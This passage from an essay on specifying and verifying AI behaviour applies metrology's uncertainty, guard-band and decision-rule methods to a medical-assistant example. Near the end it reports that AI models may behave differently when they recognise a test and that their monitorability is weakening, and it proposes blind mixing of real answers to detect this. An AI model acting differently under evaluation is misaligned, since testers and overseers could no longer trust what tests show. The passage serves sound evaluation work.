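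Since a correlation ignores any shift that applies to every question, the developer also has to check the assistant's average against the tolerance.

Finally, the few errors left in an assistant that scores near the ceiling may be the ones that matter most. Suppose that raters give the wrong yes-or-no label 10% of the time, so a perfect assistant agrees with them on 90% of questions. If 1% of questions involve a dangerous drug combination and an otherwise perfect assistant gets all of those wrong, it still agrees with the raters on 89.2% of questions, or 99% of the ceiling. Real systems can also fail in ways that an agreement score does not measure. The simulations by Park and colleagues that reached a normalised accuracy of 0.92 on the survey also overstated the effects in five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of about five. The developer of the medical assistant should test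 the dangerous combinations separately and read the answers on which the assistant and the raters disagree most.

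## Test whether the system stays within the tolerance

In the medical example, the assistant's measured value was 66 and the surveyed target was 60. The 6-point difference is within the permitted 10, but whether the assistant should pass depends on how wrong each estimate could be. The survey of 50 people had a standard uncertainty of 3.29 points, and the tester now needs the standard uncertainty of the test result.

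### Error in measuring behaviour

The tester asks the assistant a set of medical questions, and graders score the caution of each answer from 0 to 100. Developers often use AI models as graders because they are cheap and fast. The usual standard error reflects only how much the scores vary from one answer to the next. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses generalizability theory to estimate what this leaves out. In simplified form, the model is

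score = overall average + answer + instructions + temperature + grader + interactions + residual + repeat error.

"Instructions" means the wording of the prompt that tells the grader how to score, and temperature controls how random a model's output is. The interactions are between pairs of these sources, such as when a grader is strict only about certain answers. Repeat error is the variation that remains when the same grader scores the same answer again with identical settings.

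Messing applied the model to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether AI responses are safe in 12 hazard categories. Three AI graders judged 141 responses from four language models. About 94% were safe, and the graders disagreed mainly about the rest.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same category | 20.8% |
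| Grader×response | 16.7% |
| Grader×instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions alone | under 0.5% |

In this analysis and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what a tester would have reported.

Using three graders and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each reduced the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The additional graders probably accounted for most of that reduction, since the wording mattered little on its own, but the comparison changed both at once. On a fixed budget, using fewer responses to pay for more graders reduced the error by only 9%. A design that cost 120 times as much as the simplest one reduced the error by only another 5%.

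Three graders are too few to show precisely how much graders differ in general, but no single grader was responsible for the result. When Messing left out one grader at a time, the share of the variance that involved graders ranged from 68% to 83%. Averaging seems to make scores more accurate as well as more stable. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI responses, averaging several graders and instructions raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when graders scored responses from 1 to 5.

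### Why more questions are not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that the caution scores of the medical assistant's answers have a variance of 100, and that differences in strictness between graders have a variance of 9. Leaving out the smaller terms,

variance of the measured average = 100/Q + 9/G,

where Q is the number of questions and G the number of graders.

| Questions | Graders | Ordinary standard error | Actual standard uncertainty |
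|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With only one grader, asking a hundred times as many questions barely improves the estimate, but it makes the ordinary standard error much smaller. Messing found the same effect on Chatbot Arena. With 100 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one grader and one set of instructions were reasonably trustworthy. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the whole panel's average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one grader's judgments.

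Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out the consequence for benchmarks that rank AI systems. If one grader scores every system, then however many questions the benchmark contains,

highest reliability = system variance / (system variance + system×grader variance).

The system×grader variance measures how much graders disagree about which systems are better. It stays in the formula because new questions do not change who is grading.

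Anand collected 350,000 scores from nine AI graders on four sets of questions to measure this ceiling. On MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, the ceiling for a single grader was 0.60, but the panel included a deliberately weak grader and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798, just below the conventional standard of 0.80. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions took five graders. On the other three sets, the ceiling for one current grader was between 0.83 and 0.93. Adding questions cannot raise the ceiling, but it may be high enough if the graders and questions are good.

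Better instructions can reduce the number of graders needed. When Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a wider scale and supply reference answers to some questions, the number needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking graders which of two responses was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this experiment covered only 11 systems. These comparisons also introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

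These reliabilities ignore strictness that affects every system equally, but such strictness matters for a tolerance because it shifts the measured level. Pairwise comparisons could still help if the tester wrote reference answers at known levels of caution, such as 50, 60 and 70, and asked graders whether the assistant's answer was more or less cautious than each. The tester should vary the order of the two answers. This would be a new use of the method, and someone would have to check that users agree with the levels of the reference answers.

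A technical fault can also hide grading error. In Anand's study, the service that connected to the graders initially answered 99.8% of repeated requests with a saved copy of the first score. The graders would have seemed perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked the response IDs.

### Graders who read the specification differently

Grading is harder when graders must judge whether a response complies with a long document. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full OpenAI Model Spec and asked them to judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. The responses answered prompts that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice.

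| Grader | Responses flagged as non-compliant or ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% |
| o3 | 35.5% |

The compliance rate for the same responses would therefore have been 52% with one grader and 64.5% with another. Pairs of graders agreed on 68–77% of responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on 68%, and would have agreed on 51% even if each had flagged responses at random at its own rate.

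How a tester combines the verdicts matters even more. On the prompts where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of graders had to flag each response, and 49.4% of the time if one grader was enough. These prompts were deliberately difficult and the graders are no longer current, so agreement on everyday questions is probably better.

Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant provided one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Adding graders would make the vote on this case more stable, but the people who write the specification would still have to decide whether its rule on accuracy covers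 omissions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that no grader was consistently strict or lenient, so a tester could not correct the scores by adding a constant to each. For the medical assistant, the tester can reduce disagreement among graders by describing several levels of caution and giving examples of each.

Graders can also agree with one another and still use a scale badly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine AI models to rate 5,990 social media comments using a hate speech survey developed for people. The models put the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.916), but required much stronger evidence before calling a comment dehumanising or violent. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), yet moving up to a stronger answer sometimes took less hateful content than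 the step before it.

Sachdeva and Boudol also tested 33 models on a smaller set of comments and found that more capable models tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). If caution ratings behave similarly, a developer who switches to a newer grader between two tests could mistake the difference between graders for a change in the assistant. Rescoring some of the old answers with the new grader would reveal this.

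### How likely the system is to conform

The tester in the example uses 100 questions and three graders, so the uncertainty of the assistant's measured behaviour is 2 points. If the errors in the survey and the test are unrelated,

u = √(3.29² + 2²) = 3.85.

The errors may be related if the tester asks the assistant the same questions that users saw in the survey. An unusually risky set of questions would raise both the caution users want and the caution a good assistant shows, so part of the error would cancel when the tester subtracts one from the other. This helps only if the developer has not trained the assistant on those questions.

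OIML calls the probability that the true value lies within the tolerance the conformance probability. If the measured value is y and the errors follow a bell curve,

conformance probability = Φ((upper limit − y) / u) − Φ((lower limit − y) / u),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. OIML gives the example of a motor oil whose viscosity has to be between 12.5 and 16.3 square millimetres per second. A laboratory measures 13.6 with a standard uncertainty of 1.8. The measured value is comfortably inside the limits, but the probability that the oil conforms is only 66%.

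Including the uncertainty of a surveyed target extends the guide's method. In the medical example, y is the measured difference of 6, the limits are −10 and 10, and the conformance probability is about 85%. This assumes that the tester knew little about the difference beforehand. If nearly every earlier version of the assistant had been close to its target, the probability would be higher.

The measurement capability index compares the tolerance with the uncertainty:

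Cm = T / (4u).

By convention, Cm is the tolerance divided by four standard uncertainties. This is the width of a range that extends two standard uncertainties on each side of the measured value, which contains the true value about 95% of the time. Here Cm is 20 / (4 × 3.85), or 1.30, so this range takes up about 77% of the tolerance that the specification gives the assistant.

### Three decision rules

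The tester still has to turn this probability into a verdict, using a decision rule that states in advance which measured values pass and how the tester will allow for uncertainty. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom's laboratory accreditation service (UKAS), calls a verdict that ignores uncertainty altogether "worthless", because nobody knows the risk that it is wrong.

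Under simple acceptance, the tester passes any system whose measured value is within the tolerance. If the true value is exactly at the limit, the chance of a pass is about 50%. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for an index that factories use to approve suppliers. A larger sample narrows the range of doubtful cases, but a process exactly at the threshold still has about an even chance of approval.

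Laboratories therefore add a condition, as in one rule OIML describes for measuring instruments, which allows simple acceptance only if Cm is at least 3. The medical test would need a combined uncertainty of 1.67 points or less to meet this condition.

Under guarded acceptance, the tester moves the acceptance limits inwards by a guard band of width

w = r × U, where U = 2u.

A common choice is r = 1, which makes the guard band two standard uncertainties wide. In the example, w is 7.7 points, so the assistant passes only if the measured difference is within ±2.3 points. At the edge of that range, the probability that the true difference is outside the tolerance is about 2.3%.

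Guarded rejection moves the limits outwards instead, so the tester fails only systems that are clearly outside the tolerance. OIML gives the example of a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of 107 kilometres per hour or more. In the medical example, the assistant fails only if the measured difference exceeds ±17.7.

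The next table shows how often the assistant would pass under each rule if the survey and the test were both repeated many times, with a combined uncertainty of 3.85.

| True difference | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 10 (the limit) | 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 15 | 10% | under 0.1% | 76% |
| 20 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 28% |

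Guarded acceptance puts most of the risk on the developer, since even a perfect assistant would fail to pass more than half the time. Guarded rejection puts it on the users, since an assistant that is 15 points off would usually pass. Simple acceptance divides the risk between them. Guarded acceptance seems right for releasing a medical assistant, because patients cannot check the measurement and the developer can pay for a better one. A regulator who wants to fine a developer has more reason to use guarded rejection.

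Protecting users means rejecting some products that conform, even when measurements are good. In OIML's example of a factory that makes resistors, 90 out of 100 conform to the specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band accepts 84, of which 83 conform, but 7 of the 16 it rejects also conform. A factory can discard a few good resistors cheaply, whereas a developer may have spent months on the one assistant that fails.

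The developer does not have to discard it. UKAS also describes rules with a third outcome, "retest", for results that are neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. If the medical specification combines both guard bands in this way, a result within ±2.3 passes, a result beyond ±17.7 fails, and any other result is reported as insufficient evidence.

### The link to equivalence testing

Statisticians arrive at almost the same rule differently, through equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic medicine behaves like the original. The tester starts by assuming that the difference is too large, and then has to reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is above the upper limit and the hypothesis that it is below the lower limit.

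If each test has a 5% risk of error, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within the tolerance. The guard band is then 1.645 standard uncertainties, and the medical assistant passes within ±3.7. The guard band of 2u corresponds to a risk of about 2.3%. OIML similarly notes that if a range that contains the true value with 95% probability lies entirely within the tolerance, the conformance probability is at least 95%.

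An ordinary significance test would be the wrong tool because the tester assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that, so poor measurement makes the test easier to pass. With u at 3.85, the tester would find no significant difference as long as the measured difference was below 7.6 points. With a much worse survey and a u of 8, the measured difference could be as large as 15.7 points and still not be significant. An equivalence test avoids this problem because poor measurement makes it harder to pass.

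### The verdict on the medical assistant

With a measured difference of 6, the assistant passes under simple acceptance. Under the combined rule, it neither passes nor fails, and the tester should report that it probably conforms but the evidence is too weak for a pass.

Testing the assistant more is cheaper than surveying people, but it does not reduce the survey's error, because every test compares the assistant with the same survey estimate. Even if the tester knew the assistant's behaviour perfectly, u would fall only to 3.29. The next table shows the effect of better measurement.

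| Uncertainty of the target | Uncertainty of the behaviour | Combined u | Cm | Pass within | Chance that a perfect assistant passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 2 | 3.85 | 1.30 | ±2.3 | 45% |
| 3.29 | 0 | 3.29 | 1.52 | ±3.4 | 70% |
| 1.60 | 2 | 2.56 | 1.95 | ±4.9 | 94% |
| 1.60 | 1 | 1.88 | 2.65 | ±6.2 | 99.9% |

The uncertainty of 1.60 comes from the largest survey considered earlier, with 200 people, 80 prompts and four occasions. Four separate surveys of 50 people would be nearly as good, giving a pass range of ±4.8. If the measured difference remained at 6 after the better survey, the assistant would pass only if the developer also halved the uncertainty of the test, for example by using 12 graders and 400 questions. A new survey would probably also change the estimate of 60, so the difference could grow or shrink.

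The developer could also make the assistant less cautious, aiming for a measured level close to 60. This may be the easiest solution, and it is legitimate if the developer then tests the new version on fresh questions. Repeating the test until the assistant passes is not legitimate, because it can pass by chance. If a developer tried five independent test set-ups, each with an uncertainty of 2 points, the most favourable result would be about 2.3 points below the average.

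This kind of selection happens in practice. Messing cites evidence that Meta's Llama 4 had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before its launch and that only the best score was published. In a simulation with that many variants and a single AI grader, selection alone added an expected 56 points to a model's rating. Averaging three graders and five versions of the instructions reduced the gain to 32 points. The tester should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and average all the results.

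### What guard bands miss

A guard band protects only against errors that the tester has included in u. If the questionnaire's opening story about a harmed patient raised the estimated target by 5 points, an assistant that was really 10 points too cautious would appear only 5 points too cautious on average. Its chance of passing under guarded acceptance would rise from 2% to 21%. Widening the guard band by 5 points to allow for the bias would leave no pass range with the original survey, and only ±1.2 with the best measurements in the table. Choosing the wrong target is worse still, because matching the average precisely doesn't help if the developer should have set a limit that few users want crossed.

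The test questions may also differ from real ones. Messing warns that a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete results. A test of 100 tidy questions about common medicines cannot show how the assistant responds to a worried parent who leaves out the dose.

A study of a very different technology suggests how large the gap between test results and performance in new conditions can be. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that use a phone's magnetic sensor to locate people in a mine. On a scale where 1 is perfect, testing on a random part of the original data overstated performance by 0.14 compared with testing on new phones, and by 0.41 compared with testing on new people. Chatbots may be less sensitive to such changes, but testers can use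 the same method by holding back whole types of question or groups of users.

An average, like an agreement score, can hide rare but serious failures. If the assistant answered the most dangerous 1% of questions at a caution level of 0 instead of 90, its average would fall by only 0.9 points. Platte and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained the same model repeatedly. One version of their design clearly passed a test based on its average, but its 5% quantile, the level that only the worst 5% of training runs fall below, was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. They therefore use that quantile to decide whether to use a system. A developer who retrains the medical assistant should test the version that users will get, because a good average over several training runs does not guarantee that each one is safe.

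In the separate test of dangerous drug combinations, the tester needs about 300 random cases with no misses, or about 470 with one miss, to show with 95% confidence that the assistant gives a warning at least 99% of the time.

These numbers assume that the grader always recognises a missing warning. If it overlooks one in ten, an assistant that omits 1.1% of warnings will appear to omit only about 1%. In an example from UKAS, a laboratory examiner may classify a smell only after showing at least 99.5% reliability in a daily test. An AI grader could take a similar test on answers with known omissions.

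Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If the medical assistant is more careful when it suspects a test, extra test questions will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

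The developer can look for such a difference by mixing answers from real conversations, with users' permission, among the test answers and having the same graders score them all without knowing which are which. The graders' general strictness then cancels out. With 100 answers of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 5 points would be easy to detect. The real questions should be similar in type and risk to the test questions, because otherwise the questions could cause the gap. If a gap remains when the questions are similar, the developer should base the verdict on the answers from real use.

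## Recognise a target too noisy to specify or verify

The evidence was too weak to pass the medical assistant, but a better survey could change that. With some targets, the problem is harder to fix. A developer cannot specify a target when the data do not show what it is, for example if users favour warnings under one wording of the question and direct answers under another. Even when the target is clear, a developer cannot verify it if no practical test can show that a system meets it.

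Either problem can occur without the other. A tester can measure precisely whether an assistant's caution is 60, even if the target of 60 merely reflects a leading question. Everyone may agree that an assistant should never reveal a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, but no finite test can prove that it never will. The checks and remedies below come mostly from metrology and medicine. Using them to decide when to change or abandon a target in an AI specification is new.

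### Signs that the data do not settle the target

One sign that a target is too noisy is that the option people favour changes with things that should not matter. The developer can check for this by repeating the survey with equivalent wording and on another day, then reanalysing the answers with a different but equally reasonable rule for excluding careless raters. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies of what a driverless car should do in a dilemma. People's decisions depended on their personal perspective and on whether they decided intuitively, in every dilemma used. Users of the medical assistant might similarly ask for more warnings when they imagine reading the answer as a worried parent than as a patient.

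The favoured option can also change by chance. Suppose 55% of users really prefer direct answers, and the developer tests two wordings on each of two days, surveying 100 new people for each wording each day. The chance that all four surveys show a majority for direct answers is below 50%. With 1,000 people in each survey, it is above 99%. The developer should therefore compare the differences between versions with the sampling error before attributing them to the wording.

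Some variation is also harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train a model on that preference. They object when the variation follows features the model should ignore, such as the order of the options, or when there is no preference at all.

Another sign is that the uncertainty range includes values that call for opposite behaviour. A wide range is fine if every value in it leads to the same decision. If between 70% and 95% of users want a warning about overdoses, a majority wants one wherever the true figure lies. But suppose the assistant has to state a dose if users want a caution level below 50, and refer them to a pharmacist if they want a higher one. The survey of 50 people gave a range from 54 to 66, so the assistant should refer users to a pharmacist. The survey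 that asked five people two questions would give a range from 41 to 79, which is too wide to decide between the two.

Values can reverse a medical decision. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, describe two panels that used the same trial to choose between aspirin and clopidogrel, a more expensive drug, for patients with diseased arteries. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The panel on peripheral vascular disease had the opposite priorities and recommended aspirin. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate given each panel's stated values. A patient survey too noisy to distinguish between those priorities could not have shown which drug to recommend, however good the trial was.

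A target is also in doubt if most of the inconsistency comes from people without an opinion, because asking them again will not reveal one. The developer can judge how serious this is by adding a "no opinion" option to the survey and counting the people who still give an opinion. If a fifth of users have no opinion, the developer can set the target from the rest and say so, but if four-fifths have none, the target describes a small minority who may differ from everyone else.

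Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain inconsistent answers, so better screening would not solve the problem. Inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently. They also consider a richer statistical model, such as one that gives each annotator a separate error rate. Such a model can give unreliable answers less weight, but it cannot recover an opinion that a person does not have.

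### Whether any affordable test could show conformity

A developer can check whether a target is verifiable before building the system. The measurement capability index Cm compares the tolerance with the uncertainty, so choosing a minimum Cm sets a limit on the combined uncertainty of the survey and the test:

largest permitted u = T / (4 × minimum Cm).

The survey uses up part of this, which leaves

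room for the test = √(largest permitted u² − u of the target²).

If the survey's uncertainty alone exceeds the limit, no test of the system can help.

The medical tolerance has a full width of 20 points. At a Cm of 1, u is 5, and guard bands of 2u on each side take up all 20 points, so there is no acceptance interval. If a tester instead passes any result with a conformance probability of at least 95%, OIML shows that at a Cm of 1 only results in about the central tenth of the tolerance pass. Here, those are measured differences of no more than 1 point either way.

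The next table shows how the chance of passing rises with Cm when the guard bands are 2u wide.

| Cm | Combined u | Pass within | Chance that a perfect assistant passes | Chance that an assistant 3 points off passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | no interval | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | ±3.3 | 68% | 51% |
| 2 | 2.5 | ±5.0 | 95% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.7 | ±6.7 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The rule from legal metrology that allows simple acceptance only if Cm is at least 3 would limit u to 1.67 in the medical example. The largest survey considered earlier, with 64,000 ratings, already contributes 1.60. That leaves less than half a point for uncertainty in measuring the assistant's behaviour. With the illustrative differences in strictness between graders, the tester would need about 40 graders to stay within that limit, however many questions they scored. It would be hard to find 40 AI models whose errors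 are unrelated.

The developer could still make the target verifiable by spending the money differently. Eight separate surveys, each with 50 new people and 20 new prompts on a different occasion, would have a combined u of about 1.17 and need only 8,000 ratings. The tester could then meet the rule with 10 graders and 200 questions. A developer should therefore try several designs before declaring a target unverifiable.

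These cut-offs are conventions. OIML calls the factor of 4 in the definition of Cm "arbitrary", and the minimum of 3 comes from a rule for checking measuring instruments, not opinions. Under simple acceptance, a minimum of 3 means that an assistant 3 points beyond the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. With guard bands, a Cm of 2 is enough to give a perfect assistant a 95% chance of passing. The developer should choose the minimum before seeing the results, based on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

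Some uncertainty remains however much the developer spends. JCGM, the joint committee whose guide OIML reproduces, calls the part that comes from limited detail in a quantity's definition "definitional uncertainty". The averages for the four versions of the questionnaire considered earlier typically differed from the overall level by 3 points. If the specification does not state which wording defines "caution", the target is vague by about that much even if every user answers, and Cm cannot exceed 20 / (4 × 3), or 1.67. Defining the target by one wording or by the average of all four would remove this vagueness, but the developer would have to justify the choice.

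### What to do instead

The responses below are roughly in order of preference. The earlier ones keep more of the original requirement, so a developer should normally rule them out before considering the later ones.

| Response | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Measure again | The D-study predicts that an affordable survey will be precise enough |
| Repair the question | Answers depend on the wording, or the survey forces people to choose |
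| Coarsen the target | The data settle a broad category or an order, and the lost detail does little harm |
| Set a one-sided limit | Errors in one direction are much worse, and another rule restrains the other direction |
| Let the system ask the user | Users know what they want, and the consequences fall mainly on them |
| Specify a procedure | People disagree about the outcome but accept a way of reaching it |
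| Leave the matter open and say so | Nothing above works |

Measuring again helps most when the noise comes from too few people, prompts or days. It may also help when people's views are still forming. Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median by how often they changed their answers to repeated pairs, and by how much the models of their choices changed between sessions. Neural networks trained on each participant's own choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for those who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The researchers suggest showing people with unstable preferences more cases until their preferences settle, or pointing out their inconsistencies, but neither approach guarantees a stable answer.

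Repairing the question often means offering more answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data must generally choose between two options and cannot call them incomparable. It concludes that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start". That conclusion goes too far, because many comparisons have a clear winner and indifferent people may split evenly. But forced choices do hide the difference between indifference and incomparability, which matters for the specification. If a user is indifferent between a direct answer and a cautious one, adding a useful sentence to the direct answer should make the user prefer it. If the user still cannot decide, the two answers probably involve values that the user cannot weigh against each other, and the specification should not treat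 the answers as equally good.

A coarser target must not give the system a wider tolerance just because the data are noisy. Suppose the developer replaces the target of 60 with a "medium" band from 33 to 67. With a u of 3.29, there is a 98% chance that the true average lies in that band, so the data are precise enough to choose the category. But an assistant at 35 would also comply, and at the illustrative costs used earlier, its 25-point deviation would cost users $12.50 per conversation instead of the permitted $2. A ranking may be a better coarse target. The pilot ranked questions quite reliably by how much caution they need, so the specification could require more caution about drug interactions than about sleep, even if the right level for each is uncertain.

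A one-sided limit is easier to verify because the developer can move the system away from it. If the standard uncertainty u is 5 points, no assistant can pass a limit of 10 points in both directions with guard bands of 2u. Suppose instead the specification requires only that the assistant be no more than 10 points less cautious than users want. For 95% confidence, the guard band is 1.64u, or 8.2 points, so the assistant passes if it measures at most 1.8 points less cautious than users want. An assistant that is actually 3 points too cautious would pass 83% of the time, though users would get slightly more caution than they want.

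If the assistant asks users how much warning they want, the developer doesn't have to find one level that suits everyone, but users without a settled view may form one from the way the assistant asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences is not enough, because a system can do so by shaping what people come to want. The developer can test for this by giving random groups of users different but equivalent wordings of the question. With 400 users per wording, the difference between the shares who choose full warnings has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be good evidence that the wording influences users' choices. Asking is also unsuitable when other people bear the consequences, as when a parent chooses how much warning to receive about a child's medicine.

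### Specifying a procedure or leaving the matter open

Medical guidelines are a working example of how to specify a procedure. GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations, distinguishes strong recommendations, which most patients would want to follow, from weak ones, which many would not. The more uncertain a panel is about patients' values, or the more those values vary, the more likely it is to make a weak recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) keeps the distinction but calls weak recommendations "conditional".

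The strength of a recommendation also changes how a hospital should assess its doctors. If the recommendation is strong, the hospital can use it as a quality standard and count how many patients received the treatment. Andrews and colleagues consider that count inappropriate for a weak recommendation. The hospital should instead check whether doctors properly informed patients and helped them make a decision that fitted their own values.

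A specification for the medical assistant could similarly require it to state the main risk, give the alternatives and ask what matters to the user before suggesting a course of action. Graders can mark each step yes or no, so they will probably agree more than they would about a caution level. However, an assistant can complete every step and still steer the user, for example by describing one alternative in frightening terms, so the tester should also check whether users understood their options. Choosing the steps also involves values.

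Leaving a matter open is the last resort. GRADE accepts three reasons for making no recommendation:

1. The evidence about a treatment's effects is so weak that any recommendation would be speculation.
2. The benefits and harms are closely balanced, and people's values are unknown or vary too much.
3. The options have such different drawbacks that it makes little sense to speak of typical values.

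Its example of the third is thalassaemia major, a serious inherited blood disorder. A transplant may cure it but carries a 33% risk of early death, while continued treatment means lasting illness and an uncertain future. A panel may decide that the only sensible advice is for the patient and doctor to discuss the choice.

Even so, GRADE discourages panels from staying silent, because doctors have to treat the patient anyway and will rarely study the question as thoroughly as the panel did. Andrews and colleagues quote the US Preventive Services Task Force: "Decision makers do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence." A panel that makes no recommendation should state why. A panel can also recommend that a treatment be used only in research, if the evidence is insufficient and a study would be likely to reduce the uncertainty at a reasonable cost. A developer could likewise limit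 an unsettled behaviour to a trial with volunteers, and state what the trial has to find before the behaviour becomes part of the specification.

### Objections to leaving values unspecified

People are often least consistent about the questions that matter most. In the kidney experiments, for example, participants changed their answers most often when the choice was hard. A developer who dropped every noisy target could end up with detailed rules about formatting and none about scarce medical treatment. That risk is a strong reason to keep looking for a usable target, but it does not make a noisy estimate more accurate.

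The developer can also set a firm limit on weak evidence if the possible harm is severe. GRADE normally reserves strong recommendations for good evidence, but it lists five exceptions. One is a treatment with modest, well-established benefits and weak evidence of a catastrophic harm, such as testosterone for men who have or may develop prostate cancer. These exceptions concern uncertainty about a treatment's effects, but extending them to uncertainty about values seems justified where almost everyone wants to avoid the outcome, even if they disagree about how much inconvenience to accept in return.

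Some limits should not depend on surveys. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars, people preferred to save the young over the old. *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes* recounts critics' reply that building such preferences into cars would discriminate against some people and infringe their rights. A German government commission on automated driving also restricted which personal characteristics a car may consider in such a dilemma, according to *How does the method change what we measure?*. A more precise survey would not answer the critics, because they object to using the preference at all. Similarly, the medical assistant's duty to warn about dangerous drug combinations rests on the danger, not on how many users want the warning. The tester still has to verify that the assistant meets such limits.

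Developers could also claim that a target is too noisy to avoid committing to it, especially since they control the survey budget. This is harder if they have to publish the feasibility calculation, the variance components and the cheapest design that would be precise enough. At 50 cents per rating, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget, the 8,000 ratings for the medical target would cost about $4,000, plus recruitment. A company that called this target unmeasurable would have chosen not to measure it. Any target that a developer leaves open should have a review date and a named person responsible for it.

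Finally, a system still acts in cases its specification doesn't cover. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of kidney patients that people had already judged. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, whereas the models departed from their own most common choice in only 0.2–6% of answers. Given a coin flip as a third option, people used it much more than the models did. In several of the controversial cases, most models consistently favoured the patient most people did not choose.

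Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, and repeated answers from one model are not the same as answers from many people. But a company that uses a single model for every decision would apply that model's choice to everyone. Training on people's decisions made the models express indecision more often, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

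The specification should therefore state what the system does while a question remains open. The medical assistant could give the standard warning from the medicine's leaflet and tell the user that people differ on how much more they want to know. A tester can check that behaviour now, and the developer can replace it when better evidence arrives.
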